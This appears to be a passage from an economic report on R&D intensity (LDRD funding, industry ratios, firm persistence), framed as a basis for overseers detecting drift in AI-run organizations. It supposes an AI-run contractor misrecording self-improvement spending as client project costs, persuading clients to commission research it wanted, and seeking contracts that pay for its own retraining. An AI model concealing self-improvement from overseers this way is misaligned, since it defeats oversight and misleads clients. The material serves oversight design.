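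The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) gives a total of 1.01 billion dollars for 2,648 laboratory directed research and development (LDRD) projects, an average of about 380,000 dollars each. That was 4.25 percent of the laboratories' cost base, which excludes LDRD and major construction. Own-funded research and development in aerospace is a similar percentage, but of sales rather than cost.

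A provision that Congress added to the U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* (LDRD) (2025) lets the energy secretary authorize LDRD rates of up to 6 percent. Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the three laboratories that design nuclear weapons, charged 5.9, 5.5 and 5.5 percent in 2025. They accounted for about half of all laboratory costs but two-thirds of LDRD spending. The other 14 laboratories, which have the same owner and the same ceiling, had a combined rate of 2.9 percent. Fermilab, which studies particle physics, charged only 0.7 percent.

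Like independent research, LDRD is part of overhead, so every customer pays for some of it. Outside customers accounted for $4.0 billion of the $23.7 billion cost base. A laboratory's proposal to another federal agency must state how much the project will contribute to LDRD, and an agency that goes ahead acknowledges that LDRD benefits it. The Department of Energy must also review and agree to each LDRD project before work starts.

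Most of the evidence that these rules work comes from the people who apply them. The department's financial officers certified that the 2025 spending met the legal requirements. Each laboratory reviewed its own projects and concluded that defense, non-defense and homeland security customers had each received relevant research worth at least what they had paid in. The laboratories have an interest in finding their own projects relevant, though an outside auditor might reach the same conclusion.

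### Commissioned and self-chosen research

Commissioned research is work that a client requested, and self-chosen research is work that the organization selected, even if clients later pay for it. The defense records show why these terms are more useful than "customer-funded" and "own-funded" for judging drift.

| Type of research | Who chooses the project | Who pays | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
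| Contract research | The customer | The customer, directly | The terms of the contract |
| Independent research | The contractor | Customers through overhead, and the contractor for whatever it cannot recover | Rules on which costs the government will repay |
| Laboratory Directed Research and Development | The laboratory | The laboratory's customers, through overhead | A spending ceiling and approval of each project |

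For an AI-run organization, the self-chosen part of its research would be the better place to look for drift, because no client asked for it. A large amount would not be suspicious in itself, since the US government created LDRD to let its laboratories choose some of their own work.

The distinction is also less clear in practice than in the table, because contractors often propose the projects that customers then order. A persuasive AI-run contractor could get its clients to commission the research it already wanted to do. A commission is therefore good evidence only if the client understood the project and could easily have refused it.

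### An AI-run contractor that bills a client for its own improvement

Suppose an AI-run contractor writes maintenance-planning software for a navy under a contract that reimburses its costs. The project costs 240 in one year. Other clients bring in 700, and the contractor spends 40 of that on research it chose itself. It also spends 60 on improving the AI systems that run the company, but records the 60 as a development cost of the navy project. The navy therefore pays 300, which brings the contractor's revenue to 1,000.

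| | As the contractor records it | With the 60 classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned research | 300 | 240 |
| Self-chosen research | 40 | 100 |
| All research as a share of revenue | 34% | 34% |
| Self-chosen research as a share of revenue | 4% | 10% |

Misclassification doesn't change total research intensity, so an overseer who followed only the total would miss it. One who followed only self-chosen research would see 4 percent, about the same as own-funded research in aerospace. Separating the two kinds of research helps only if someone checks that the work is classified correctly.

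Research counts as independent if the contract did not require it. If the contractor's systems could already do what the navy asked, the 60 belongs in overhead. The navy's project is about a quarter of the contractor's work, so the navy would then pay about 15 of the 60, and the other clients' prices would have to cover the rest. Under a fixed-price contract, the false label would not raise the navy's price, but it would still hide the self-improvement spending from anyone who relied on the ratio.

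The test is harder to apply when the project needs better systems. For example, the contractor's AI might need retraining to read the navy's repair records. The contractor can then properly charge the navy for the retraining, although the retrained system will also serve every other client. A contractor that wanted to improve itself could seek out such projects, and each bill would be correct. To detect this, an overseer would have to look at its contracts over several years, including any it accepted at a loss because they required retraining.

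Ownership offers another check. According to Lockheed Martin's annual report, purchasing rules give the US government certain rights in inventions that contractors develop with its money, and the government may let competitors use them. On similar terms, the navy would have a claim to use the improvements it paid for. If an AI-run contractor charged the retraining to the navy but treated the improved system as entirely its own, an auditor could find the contradiction by comparing the invoice with the license.

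## What long-run series show about stability

Research intensity has been roughly stable in software, but it has risen a great deal in drugs and chips since the late 1990s. An overseer who judges an AI-run drug or chip organization against 2023 ratios may therefore be using an outdated baseline within a few years. A single firm's ratio can also change more in one year than its industry's does in ten.

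### American business as a whole

The longest series compares business-funded research with the size of the economy. According to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), business funding was below 1.00 percent of gross domestic product through the 1960s, reached 1.81 percent in 2014 and stood at an estimated 2.54 percent in 2024. Federal funding fell from a peak of 1.86 percent in 1964 to 0.63 percent. These figures show only the direction of change. They can't serve as a benchmark for a company's research relative to its own sales, because gross domestic product counts the value that every business and government adds.

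Data on the ratio of R&D to sales go back almost as far, but the definitions have changed. The table uses the measure closest to NCSES's current one, which counts R&D regardless of who pays for it.

| Year | Research as a share of sales |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 3.4% |
| 1998 | 3.6% |
| 2002 | 3.9% |
| 2003 | 3.5% |
| 2004, 2005 and 2006 | 3.7% each year |
| 2018 | 4.1% |
| 2019 | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 5.1% |

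The ratios for 1997 and 1998 are research totals divided by sales totals, both from Wolfe (2000), *U.S. Industrial R&D Performers Report Increased R&D in 1998*, published for the National Science Foundation. The ratios for 2002 to 2004 come from a government table, *Research and Development (R&D) Funds in R&D-Performing Manufacturing and Nonmanufacturing Companies*, and a later edition extends the series to 2006. The 2018 figure is from NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, and the 2019 figure is from the following year's table.

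The ratio is lowest in the table's first year and highest in its latest. It hardly changed from 2002 to 2006, then rose by 0.4 percentage points in the twelve years to 2018 and by 1 point in the next five. The table may understate the rise before 2018, because the older figures count only the sales of companies that perform research, while the newer ones also count the sales of companies that fund research without performing it. On the older basis, the 2018 and 2019 ratios would be 4.3 and 4.6 percent.

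Changes from one year to the next are small. R&D funded by companies themselves or other nonfederal sources was 3.8, 3.6, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.3 percent of net sales in 2001 to 2005, according to Science and Engineering Indicators' *Company and other (nonfederal) R&D fund share of net sales* (2008). The largest yearly change was 0.4 percentage points, about a tenth of the ratio.

R&D intensity can also stay steady while R&D spending and sales both grow rapidly. Research that companies paid for, including work they hired others to do in the United States, was 4.5 percent of sales in 2020, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company*, and 4.6 percent in 2022, according to the NCSES table for that year. Over those two years, spending on this research grew 29 percent, from $505 billion to $654 billion. Sales grew almost as fast, partly because of inflation.

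### Where the series break

In 2023, some companies stopped reporting spending that did not count as research. This reporting change matters most because it affects the ratios an overseer is most likely to use. According to NCSES, it also affects the projected 2024 figures. Earlier years were not revised, so a comparison of 2023 with 2022 mixes changes in spending with changes in reporting.

SSTI reported that business research grew by only 0.2 percent after inflation from 2022 to 2023, following average growth of 8 percent a year since 2018, and concluded that growth had stopped. Some of the apparent stop is probably due to the new reporting. SSTI's notes on the data don't mention that change, though they do mention a smaller one made in 2018.

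NCSES gives no figure for the effect, but a forecast offers a rough clue. Before the survey results were in, the National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025) estimated 2023 business research at 735 billion dollars. The survey then counted 722 billion among companies with ten or more employees. Smaller companies accounted for about 5 billion in 2022, and adding the same amount for 2023 gives 727 billion, about 1 percent below the estimate. That gap includes ordinary forecasting error, so the true effect could be several times larger. If companies left out 5 percent of what they would once have reported, the 2023 ratio would otherwise have been about 5.4 percent instead of 5.1.

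Older breaks affect anyone who wants to go back further:

- The Bureau of Labor Statistics ran the surveys for 1953 to 1956, and the Census Bureau has collected the data since. The National Science Foundation's *Technical Notes* on the 1993 survey warn that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.
- Until 1992, the Census Bureau drew a new sample only every few years and followed part of it in between, which made it slow to notice new research companies. That year it began sampling annually and widened the list it drew from, from 154,000 companies in 1987 to nearly 2 million.
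- Around 2000, the survey moved from one official classification of industries to another, so "drugs" or "electronic components" before and after that date do not cover quite the same companies.
- In 2017 and 2018, the survey dropped companies with fewer than ten employees and those with less than 50,000 dollars of research. The second change is trivial for spending: such companies would have added about 70 million dollars to the 722 billion of 2023.

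The *Technical Notes* describe the survey's figures as better indicators of change than of level, because companies interpret the definitions differently from one another, but each presumably interprets them the same way every year. A benchmark uses the level, for which the data are less reliable. The events of 2023 show that companies' interpretations can also shift together.

When companies move between industries, they cause breaks in the series that the footnotes don't date. In the 1990s, the survey assigned each company to the industry where it had its largest payroll. Wolfe warns that a large company could shift the yearly figures for whole industries if its payroll mix changed or it merged with another company. Outside manufacturing, research funded by companies and other nonfederal sources rose by 32 percent from 1997 to 1998 while sales fell slightly, which raised the ratio of research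 to sales from 2.2 to 2.9 percent. A real increase that large in one year seems unlikely, and the survey had also just changed how it sampled industries that do little research.

An earlier edition of the *Indicators* table gives drug wholesalers a research intensity of 11.6 percent in 2003, compared with 0.5 percent for most other wholesalers. Distributing medicine requires little research. The most likely explanation is that the survey had classed some drug makers with large distribution staffs as wholesalers, which removed them from the pharmaceutical ratio for that year.

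### Drugs, chips and software

Two official observations, 25 years apart, give a rough idea of how the ratios have moved in the three industries.

| Industry | 1998 | 2023 | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 10.6% | 17.8% | 0.3 points |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 8.5% | 25.8% | 0.7 points |
| Software | 12.4% | 14.6% | 0.1 points |

The 1998 ratios again come from Wolfe's totals. They leave out federal money, which the 2023 ratios include, but outside payments of every kind added at most 1.7 percentage points to any of these industries' ratios in 2023. The 1998 software figure covers a wider group of computer and data processing services.

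*Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), gives the fullest account for drugs. CBO found that drug companies spent between 18 and 20 percent of their net revenue on research from 2005 to 2014, and more than 25 percent in 2018 and 2019. The 2019 share was almost twice that of 2000. Companies spent 83 billion dollars on research in 2019, about ten times the yearly amount in the 1980s after adjusting for inflation. CBO's ratio is higher than the official one because it used company accounts.

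Company accounts published since then show neither a continued climb nor a clear reversal. Merck, Eli Lilly and Pfizer together spent 33.1 percent of revenue on research in 2023, when Merck's acquisitions inflated the total, and 23.0 percent in 2024. Research spending by the life sciences firms in an OECD tracker grew only 2 percent after inflation in the first half of 2026, according to IT-Online.

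Estimates of the chip industry's research intensity over time depend heavily on the source. An NCSES table for 2018 gives a ratio of 10.4 percent, even though it counts research that companies hired others to do. Compared with the 25.8 percent for 2023, this would mean that research intensity more than doubled in five years. Company accounts show no increase that large. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, put the research spending of American chip companies at about 16.4 percent of sales in 2019, 19.5 percent in 2023 and 17.7 percent in 2024. A change in which companies the survey placed in the industry explains the jump better than a surge in research does.

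Research intensity has changed least in software. NCSES reported own-funded research at 14.4 percent of software publishers' sales in both 2017 and 2023. CBO, using accounts from 2000 on, found that neither software nor semiconductors went above 18 percent. An overseer who classed an organization as a software company could have used the same benchmark for two decades, but would have needed a new one every few years for an organization classed as a drug maker.

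### Persistence in single firms

Industry ratios average out much of what happens to individual firms, and an overseer would be looking at an individual organization. Persistence is the degree to which a firm's research intensity this year predicts next year's. Economists estimate it from a panel, a data set that follows the same firms over several years, with an equation such as:

this year's ratio = the firm's own constant + ρ × last year's ratio + shock

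The shock is the part the other terms don't explain, and ρ (rho) measures persistence. If ρ is 0.5, half of an unusual rise remains after one year, and a quarter remains after two. If ρ is 0.9, half remains after about six and a half years. If ρ is 1, the rise does not fade, and the series is called a random walk. The best forecast for next year is then this year's value plus any steady growth.

ρ is hard to estimate. If firms' usual ratios differ with a standard deviation of 7 points, and each firm fluctuates around its usual ratio with a standard deviation of 2 points and no carryover between years, the true persistence of a fluctuation is zero. But an economist who pooled all the firms and left out their individual constants would get 49 ÷ (49 + 4), or about 0.92, because research-heavy firms stay research-heavy. Giving each firm its own constant removes that error but creates another.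 In a short panel, a firm's estimated average includes the shocks under study, which pushes the estimate of ρ down. With eight years of data and a true value of 0.5, the estimate comes out near 0.3. Methods developed since the 1980s reduce this bias by using older values of the series, which the latest shocks cannot have influenced.

In *Patents and R and D: Is There a Lag?* (1986), Hall, Griliches and Hausman studied how long research takes to produce patents. Their panel of American manufacturing firms in the 1970s was too short to show what each firm had spent in earlier years, so they modeled how research spending changes over time. They found that a random walk describes it fairly well, so a firm that raised its budget one year was not particularly likely to cut it the next.

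This finding concerns the amount spent on research, not its ratio to sales, which rises whenever research grows faster than revenue. Even so, the finding weakens one intuitive sign of drift, a firm's failure to return to its usual research budget after a burst of spending. If budgets follow something close to a random walk, ordinary firms don't return to their usual budgets either.

### Why firms hold research steady

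Most explanations of this stability start with the people who do the research. Hall notes in *The Financing of Research and Development* (2002) that half or more of research spending typically goes to paying highly educated scientists and engineers. Much of what a firm learns from its research is in their heads, so the firm loses that knowledge when they leave, possibly for a competitor.

Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at 300,000 dollars a year each, and finding and training a replacement costs 300,000 dollars. Dismissing 20 researchers during a slump saves 6 million dollars a year, and replacing them afterwards costs 6 million. If the slump lasts one year, the firm saves nothing and loses a year of work from a fifth of its researchers. The firm is better off keeping the team unless it expects a long slump.

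*Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* (Brown and Petersen, 2011) examines how American firms used cash reserves to keep their research teams through the stock market boom and bust of 1998 to 2002. Young firms had come to depend on selling new shares, and that funding rose sharply and then collapsed. Brown and Petersen related each firm's research spending to its earlier spending, its other finances and the change in its cash holdings. They found that firms likely to have trouble raising money ran down their cash to keep research going. They estimate that this dampened the swings in young firms' research spending by about three-quarters. Mature firms smoothed their research spending without relying on cash reserves, presumably because they could raise money more easily.

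When revenue fluctuates, keeping research spending steady makes the ratio of research spending to revenue less stable. Suppose a firm has revenue of 1,000 and spends 150 on research, and its revenue drops to 600 for a year and then recovers. If the firm draws on its reserves to keep research at 150, the ratio rises from 15 to 25 percent and then returns to 15. If it cuts research in proportion to revenue, the ratio stays at 15 percent, but research spending falls by 40 percent for that year.

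An AI-run organization might behave more like a firm that cuts research when sales fall. If its researchers were AI systems on rented computers, it could halve its research in a week and restore it later with no loss of knowledge, as long as it kept its models and records. The main reason to smooth research spending, which is to retain staff and their knowledge, would then be much weaker, and its ratio could be steadier than a human-run firm's. Long contracts for computing power would have the opposite effect, because the organization would have to pay for unused capacity. Nobody has data on which effect would be larger. A volatile ratio in a human-run firm can reflect a patient decision to keep researchers through a downturn, but an overseer can't assume the same cause in an organization with no staff to retain.

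### Nvidia's ratio and Nvidia's research

Nvidia's accounts show how far R&D intensity can move for reasons that have little to do with research plans. The company's financial years end in late January, so its 2026 financial year covers most of calendar 2025.

| Financial year | Revenue (billion dollars) | Research spending (billion dollars) | Research intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 26.6% |
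| 2017 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 21.2% |
| 2018 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 18.5% |
| 2019 | 11.7 | 2.4 | 20.3% |
| 2020 | 10.9 | 2.8 | 25.9% |
| 2021 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 23.5% |
| 2022 | 26.9 | 5.3 | 19.6% |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 7.3 | 27.2% |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 8.7 | 14.2% |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 12.9 | 9.9% |
| 2026 | 215.9 | 18.5 | 8.6% |

Research spending rose every year, by between 10 and 49 percent, but its ratio to revenue changed direction four times. In financial 2020, revenue fell by 7 percent while research spending grew by 19 percent, and the ratio rose by more than 5 percentage points. In financial 2023, revenue was flat, research spending grew by 39 percent, and the ratio reached its highest value in the table.

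Then sales of chips for AI rose sharply. In financial 2024, Nvidia's research spending grew by 18 percent and its revenue by 126 percent, which cut its research intensity almost in half, to 14.2 percent. If the research budget had stayed flat, the ratio would have fallen to 12.0 percent. Between January 2023 and January 2025, research intensity fell from 27.2 to 9.9 percent, but the number of employees in research and development rose from about 19,500 to about 27,100, so the falling ratio did not mean that the company was abandoning research. IT-Online lists Nvidia, with Meta and Samsung Electronics, as one of the three companies in the OECD's panel whose research spending grew fastest in the first half of 2026.

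Pfizer shows the reverse. Sales of its Covid-19 products lifted revenue to 100 billion dollars in 2022, and Pfizer spent 11.4 percent of that on research. The next year those sales collapsed and total revenue fell by 42 percent. Pfizer cut research spending by 7 percent, so the ratio rose to 18.3 percent. A test for drift based on the ratio alone would have flagged Pfizer even though it had cut research spending.

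### How large a yearly change is ordinary

For American business as a whole, the ratio usually moves by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year, or 3 to 11 percent of its value. There is less evidence for single industries. Their long-run trends amount to less than a point a year, but the chip industry's ratio fell by 1.8 points from 2023 to 2024, or 9 percent, according to its trade association. A yearly change of up to about a tenth of the ratio therefore seems ordinary for an industry. If an official table shows a much larger change, it makes sense to check for reclassified companies before looking for an economic cause.

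The stability of research intensity varies too much between firms for a single figure to describe it. Microsoft's ratio stayed between 11.5 and 13.5 percent from financial 2018 to 2025 and never moved by more than 1.2 percentage points in a year, about 9 percent of its value. Nvidia's median yearly change in the table is about 4 points, nearly a fifth of the ratio, and its largest is 13 points, almost half. Two well-known companies are not a representative sample, but they suggest that a one-year rise from 15 to 18 percent would be unusual for an established software company and normal for a chip designer whose sales follow a product cycle.

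Slow drift can fit inside either range. The freight broker's shift of one percent of revenue a year is smaller than Microsoft's largest yearly change. Over ten years, though, it adds more to research intensity than the pharmaceutical industry added in the official figures between 1998 and 2023.

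## How far firms in the same industry differ

Few firms have a research intensity close to their industry's average. Most spend a smaller share of their sales on research, and a few spend several times the average share. If an overseer compared an AI-run organization only with the average, many ordinary firms would look unusual by the same comparison.

*Persistent heterogeneity of R&D intensities within sectors* (Coad, 2017) combines editions of the European Scoreboard to cover 4,627 of the world's largest research spenders from 2000 to 2015. Their average research intensity was 8.9 percent, but the median was 4.2 percent. The standard deviation was 12.9 percentage points, about 1.4 times the average. This ratio, called the coefficient of variation, can be used to compare dispersion between industries with very different averages.

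### Medians and tails in four industries

Those figures combine all industries. The table covers 35 large American companies in four industries, using their accounts for financial years that ended between May 2024 and early February 2025. For defense companies, it counts only research they funded themselves. A quarter of each industry's firms are at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter are at or above the upper quartile.

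| Industry | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (10 firms) | 17%, Pfizer | 21% | 23% | 28% | 36%, Regeneron |
| Chips (10 firms) | 9%, onsemi | 13% | 17% | 25% | 34%, Marvell |
| Software (10 firms) | 12%, Microsoft | 17% | 20% | 24% | 49%, Snowflake |
| Defense (5 firms) | 1%, General Dynamics | 2% | 3% | 4% | 6%, Boeing |

The other drug makers are AbbVie, Amgen, Biogen, Bristol Myers Squibb, Eli Lilly, Gilead, Merck and Vertex. The other chip companies are AMD, Analog Devices, Broadcom, Intel, Micron, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Texas Instruments. The software group also includes Adobe, Autodesk, Intuit, Oracle, Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday, and the defense group includes Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX. All are large and publicly traded, so the spread across whole industries is wider. The defense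 group has only five companies, so its quartiles are the second and fourth values.

The same ratio can be ordinary in one industry and extreme in another. Spending 13 percent of revenue on research would put a chip company at the lower quartile of its group, but it would put a drug maker below all ten companies in its own. Boeing's ratio of 6 percent is nearly five times General Dynamics's, largely because Boeing also makes airliners.

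The official averages fit these companies badly. Eight of the ten chip companies have ratios below the 2023 survey ratio for chips, 25.8 percent, while only Pfizer among the drug companies falls below the survey ratio for drugs, 17.8 percent. Part of the mismatch arises because definitions differ between surveys and company accounts, but an overseer who ignored the mismatch would conclude that most large chip companies spend too little on R&D and most large drug makers spend too much.

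### How much industry and size explain

Economists measure how well an industry classification predicts firms' research intensity by the share of the variance it explains. That share ranges from zero, where knowing a firm's industry doesn't help predict its research intensity, to 100%, where every firm matches its industry's average.

*Firm Size and R&D Intensity* (Cohen, Levin and Mowery, 1987) used data that the US Federal Trade Commission had collected from large manufacturers in the 1970s. Companies had to report separately on each line of business, so the paper could compare a conglomerate's chemical business with other chemical businesses. Industry explained nearly half of the variance in research intensity, while the size of the business and of its parent company together explained less than 1 percent. Larger businesses were more likely to do some research, but among those that did,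 size made no difference to research intensity.

Coad found that industry explains a smaller share of the variance in R&D intensity: 26 percent with 82 sectors and 32 percent with 119. He expects that still finer categories would explain more. The Scoreboard also assigns each corporate group to a single sector, which mixes businesses that the commission's data kept apart.

Even if sector explains 32 percent of the variance in R&D intensity, it helps only modestly in judging one firm. Guessing the overall average for every firm in Coad's data would typically miss by 12.9 points, and guessing the average of each firm's own sector would still miss by about 10.7. This is the strongest reason to compare an organization with the whole range of its industry, not just its average.

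Coad also found that a firm's sales alone explained 27 percent of the variance, which seems to contradict the result from the 1970s. He suspects this is because of how the Scoreboard selects companies. If a company needed a research budget of 20 million to make the list, one with sales of 100 million would have to spend 20 percent of its sales on research, while one with sales of 10 billion would need to spend only 0.2 percent. Such a list would therefore include small companies only if they were research-intensive.

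### Chance, ability and the shape of the distribution

Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *An Exploration into the Determinants of Research Intensity*, found that research intensity varied much more among firms in the same industry than traditional inputs such as labor and equipment did, as measured by the coefficient of variation. They argue that knowledge differs from these inputs. Two carmakers need roughly the same amount of steel for each car, but the result of one research project can serve any number of cars. How much research a firm wants therefore depends on how easily it can produce new knowledge and how much of the benefit it can keep for itself.

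Cohen and Klepper (1992), in *The Anatomy of Industry R&D Intensity Distributions*, found that the distribution of research intensity within a manufacturing industry typically has one peak at a low intensity and a long tail of firms with much higher intensity. Many firms do no research at all. They explain this shape with a simple process in which chance determines each firm's unobserved research ability.

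In a simplified version, every firm in an industry has ten possible research projects, each costing 2 percent of its sales, and a one-in-five chance of having the expertise for each one. Firms pursue the projects they have expertise for, so the average firm pursues two and spends 4 percent of its sales on research. About 11 percent of firms have expertise in none and do no research, while about 3 percent have expertise in at least five and spend 10 percent or more. The firms differ only by luck, not because any of them has made a mistake or has unusual aims.

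With n possible projects and a chance p of having the expertise for each, the dispersion is:

coefficient of variation = √((1 − p) ÷ (n × p))

In Cohen and Klepper's model, if an industry has ten possible projects and each firm has a one-in-five chance of pursuing each one, the coefficient of variation of research intensity is 0.63. With 40 possible projects and the same chance, average research intensity rises to 16 percent and the coefficient falls to 0.32. Firms therefore differ less, relative to the industry average, where they do more research. Coad cites an older explanation for this pattern, in which firms in research-heavy industries watch each other and copy each other's budgets. Cohen and Klepper's model produces the same pattern without any copying.

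In their explanation, firm size affects the returns to research. A process that saves one dollar per unit is worth 1,000 dollars to a firm that makes 1,000 units and 1 million dollars to a firm that makes a million. The larger firm therefore has reason to pursue weaker ideas that the smaller firm would rightly reject. As a result, it gets fewer innovations per dollar of research, which an overseer could easily mistake for waste even though the spending is sensible.

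*Industry R&D intensity distributions* (Lee, 2002) extended the work to seven industries in six countries, using a model in which differences in firms' technological competence determine the distributions. If the model is right, human-run firms may be a poor guide to how much AI-run organizations will differ, though no data exist to test this. Several organizations built on the same AI model might have nearly the same research abilities, so their R&D intensities could cluster more tightly than those of human-run firms. A departure from the typical intensity that is small by the standards of human-run firms might then be large among AI-run organizations.

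Klette and Kortum set out regularities that any model of innovating firms ought to reproduce. In Klette and Kortum (2002), *Innovating Firms and Aggregate Innovation*, which became a journal article in 2004, they list these facts among others:

- Research intensity is largely unrelated to a firm's size or growth.
- Its distribution is highly skewed, and many firms report no research.
- The differences between firms persist.
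- More productive firms have higher research intensity.

In their model, a firm is a collection of products, each won by improving on a rival's version. Research grows in proportion to the number of products, so the ratio of research to sales does not depend on firm size. Firms that make larger improvements can charge more above cost, so they earn more profit on the same sales. Two firms that spend the same share of profit on research can therefore have different research intensities. If each has sales of 100 and spends a quarter of its pre-research profit on research, a firm with a profit of 20 has a research intensity of 5 percent, and a firm with a profit of 40 has one of 10 percent.

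### Whether the differences last

Firms in one industry might settle on a common ratio for two reasons. Coad points out that the future benefits of research are too uncertain for firms to calculate the best budget, so they often rely on rules of thumb. He quotes Ralph Gomory, a former IBM executive, who said that research is "often a fixed percent of sales" and that 10 percent was reasonable for a high-tech company. Financial analysts also compare firms with their rivals and may press them toward the industry's usual figure.

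In one of two tests of this, Coad found that firms below their sector's average raised their ratios faster than firms above it. A firm 10 percentage points below the average raised its ratio about 8 percent faster in the following year than a firm at the average. The 8 percent is a share of the firm's own ratio, so a firm at 5 percent in a sector that averaged 15 would move to about 5.4 percent.

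He then found that the spread within sectors had widened. Among the 535 firms with data for the whole period, the standard deviation of the gap between a firm and its sector average rose from 4.9 points in 2000 to 5.7 in 2015. When he included firms that entered or left during the period, it rose from 9.0 to 9.8 points.

The two results are compatible because new shocks create differences between firms as old ones shrink. If firms' gaps from the industry average have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and each gap shrinks by a fifth in a year, the standard deviation would fall to 4 points. But if new products, failed projects and changes in sales add independent shocks with a standard deviation of 3 points, the spread returns to 5 points, since 4² + 3² = 5².

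Differences in research spending between companies in the same industry can persist. Coad compared the ten largest companies by sales in each of four sectors. He classes both AstraZeneca and Bayer as pharmaceutical companies, but AstraZeneca spent about 16 percent of its sales on research throughout the period and Bayer about 8 percent. Bayer also sold crop chemicals, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The ratios of research spending to sales moved slightly closer together among the ten software companies and spread apart among the ten industrial machinery companies.

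Cattaruzzo (2020), using newer statistical techniques, found some convergence within sectors but also wide differences between firms, which qualifies Coad's result without reversing it. An overseer could expect an organization to move somewhat toward its industry's typical ratio over time, but normally not to reach it. Coad's data also suggest that one firm's ratio varies much less (a standard deviation of 5.3 points) than ratios vary between firms (15.6 points).

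### Small and young firms

In the 2023 American survey, research intensity was 11 percent at companies with 10 to 249 domestic employees, 5.1 percent at those with 250 to 24,999, and 4.6 percent at the largest. The smallest group made 4 percent of all sales in the survey and did 9 percent of the research. About a quarter of its employees worked on research, compared with about one in twenty at the largest companies, according to calculations from NCSES figures.

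These numbers seem to conflict with Clancy's literature review, *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation*, which finds that research spending rises in proportion to firm size. That would leave the ratio the same for small and large firms. However, much of that literature covers large companies, and the NCSES ratios leave out companies that do no research, which most small companies don't do. The 11 percent therefore describes an unusual minority of small companies, many of them founded to develop one technology, and is a poor guide to what a typical small business spends. An AI-run freight broker that spent 11 percent would not be normal just because it had 50 employees.

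A firm's age also affects its research intensity, because research usually comes before sales. If a firm spends 40 a year on research while its revenue grows from 10 to 100 to 400, its research intensity falls from 400 to 40 to 10 percent. Compared with mature companies, it would seem to spend too much on research in its first years and a reasonable amount later.

Pigini, Sterlacchini and Valentini (2025), in *Persistence of R&D intensities in the world's top investors in R&D*, found that younger companies with low profits account for the persistently high ratios in the most research-intensive sectors. They interpret this spending as an attempt to catch up with older rivals. Spending heavily on research while earning little profit may be necessary to enter these industries, though it would look like poor discipline in a mature company.

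### Clinical-stage biotechnology firms

Clinical-stage biotechnology firms, which test drugs in patients but have no approved drug of their own to sell, have the most extreme ratios. Investors fund most of their work. The little revenue they have comes mainly from larger companies that pay for rights to a future drug or for joint research.

Intellia Therapeutics, an American company that develops gene-editing treatments, reported revenue of $36.3 million and research spending of $435.1 million in 2023. Its research intensity was about 1,200 percent, up from about 800 percent in 2022. Most of the increase came from a fall in revenue from partners, since research spending grew by only 4 percent.

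CRISPR Therapeutics, a Swiss-American company in the same field, had even larger swings before its first treatment won approval at the end of 2023.

| Year | Revenue (million dollars) | Research spending (million dollars) | Research intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 915 | 439 | 48% |
| 2022 | 1 | 462 | several hundred times revenue |
| 2023 | 371 | 387 | 104% |

Nearly all of the company's 2021 revenue was a payment from its partner Vertex. The company's research spending never changed by more than about a sixth from year to year, so the 2022 ratio mostly reflects the lack of a large payment that year.

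Firms that spend more on research than they earn in sales can distort an industry average. A simple average of Pfizer's 18.3 percent for 2023 and Intellia's ratio is about 600 percent, which describes neither company. Dividing their combined research spending by their combined sales gives about 19 percent, which is close to Pfizer's ratio but far below Intellia's. The median across a whole industry is safer, because one extreme firm counts no more than any other. Coad avoids the problem by removing every observation in which research exceeded sales, so his measures of dispersion understate the upper tail.

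Research as a share of operating expense is more informative for these firms, as it would be for an AI-run organization with little revenue. Intellia's share was 79 percent in 2023.

### Sound strategies or wasted money

Lasting differences between firms could mean that each has found a strategy that suits it, or that some spend badly for years without anyone correcting them. If most differences reflect sound strategies, a high ratio is weak evidence of a problem. If many reflect waste, the normal range includes wasteful firms, so an organization could have the kind of serious problem an overseer wants to catch and still fall within that range.

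Klette and Kortum report that research-intensive firms are more productive, which suggests that high spenders are mostly following sound strategies rather than wasting money. This does not prove that research made them productive, since successful firms may simply have more money to spend on it. Some firms also have good reason to spend heavily because they are better at research or are young and trying to catch up. Generic drug makers have good reason to spend little, because copying existing medicines takes much less research than inventing new ones.

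The evidence for bad spending is more piecemeal. *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* (Jensen, 1993) compares what large American companies spent on research and equipment in the 1980s with their value at the end of the decade. General Motors had spent far more than its value justified, and Jensen blamed boards that failed to restrain managers. The comparison relies on hindsight, and even a reasonable project can fail. It also covers equipment as well as research. It still shows that a large company with outside shareholders, auditors and a board can spend poorly for a decade.

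The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found in 2005 that, among the 1,000 public companies that spent the most on research, spending more had no clear relationship with growth, profitability or shareholder returns. Its consultants took this as a sign that how a company spends matters more than how much. The same result would also appear if every company had chosen the budget that suited it, because an extra dollar of research would then add little at any of them. The result therefore can't be used to tell sound strategies from wasteful ones.

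Both explanations probably hold for different firms, and research intensity alone isn't enough to tell which applies to a particular one. Evidence about the work itself can help, such as whether a company that spends 30 percent of its revenue on research regularly brings new products to market or has cancelled most of its projects. For an AI-run organization, an overseer could look at who uses the results. If the freight broker spends heavily on its scheduling model and deliveries become faster or cheaper, its customers benefit. If the model keeps improving on the broker's internal tests while deliveries stay the same, the spending may be waste or drift, either of which would justify a closer look.

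## What economic models say sets the ratio

Economic models help an overseer judge whether a firm's research budget is sound or wasteful by showing how much a profit-maximizing firm should spend. Such a firm should spend a large share of its revenue on research if customers respond strongly to better products and weakly to higher prices. The models also help the overseer tell good reasons for an unusual ratio from bad ones, such as the claim that AI has made research cheaper.

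### The Dorfman-Steiner condition

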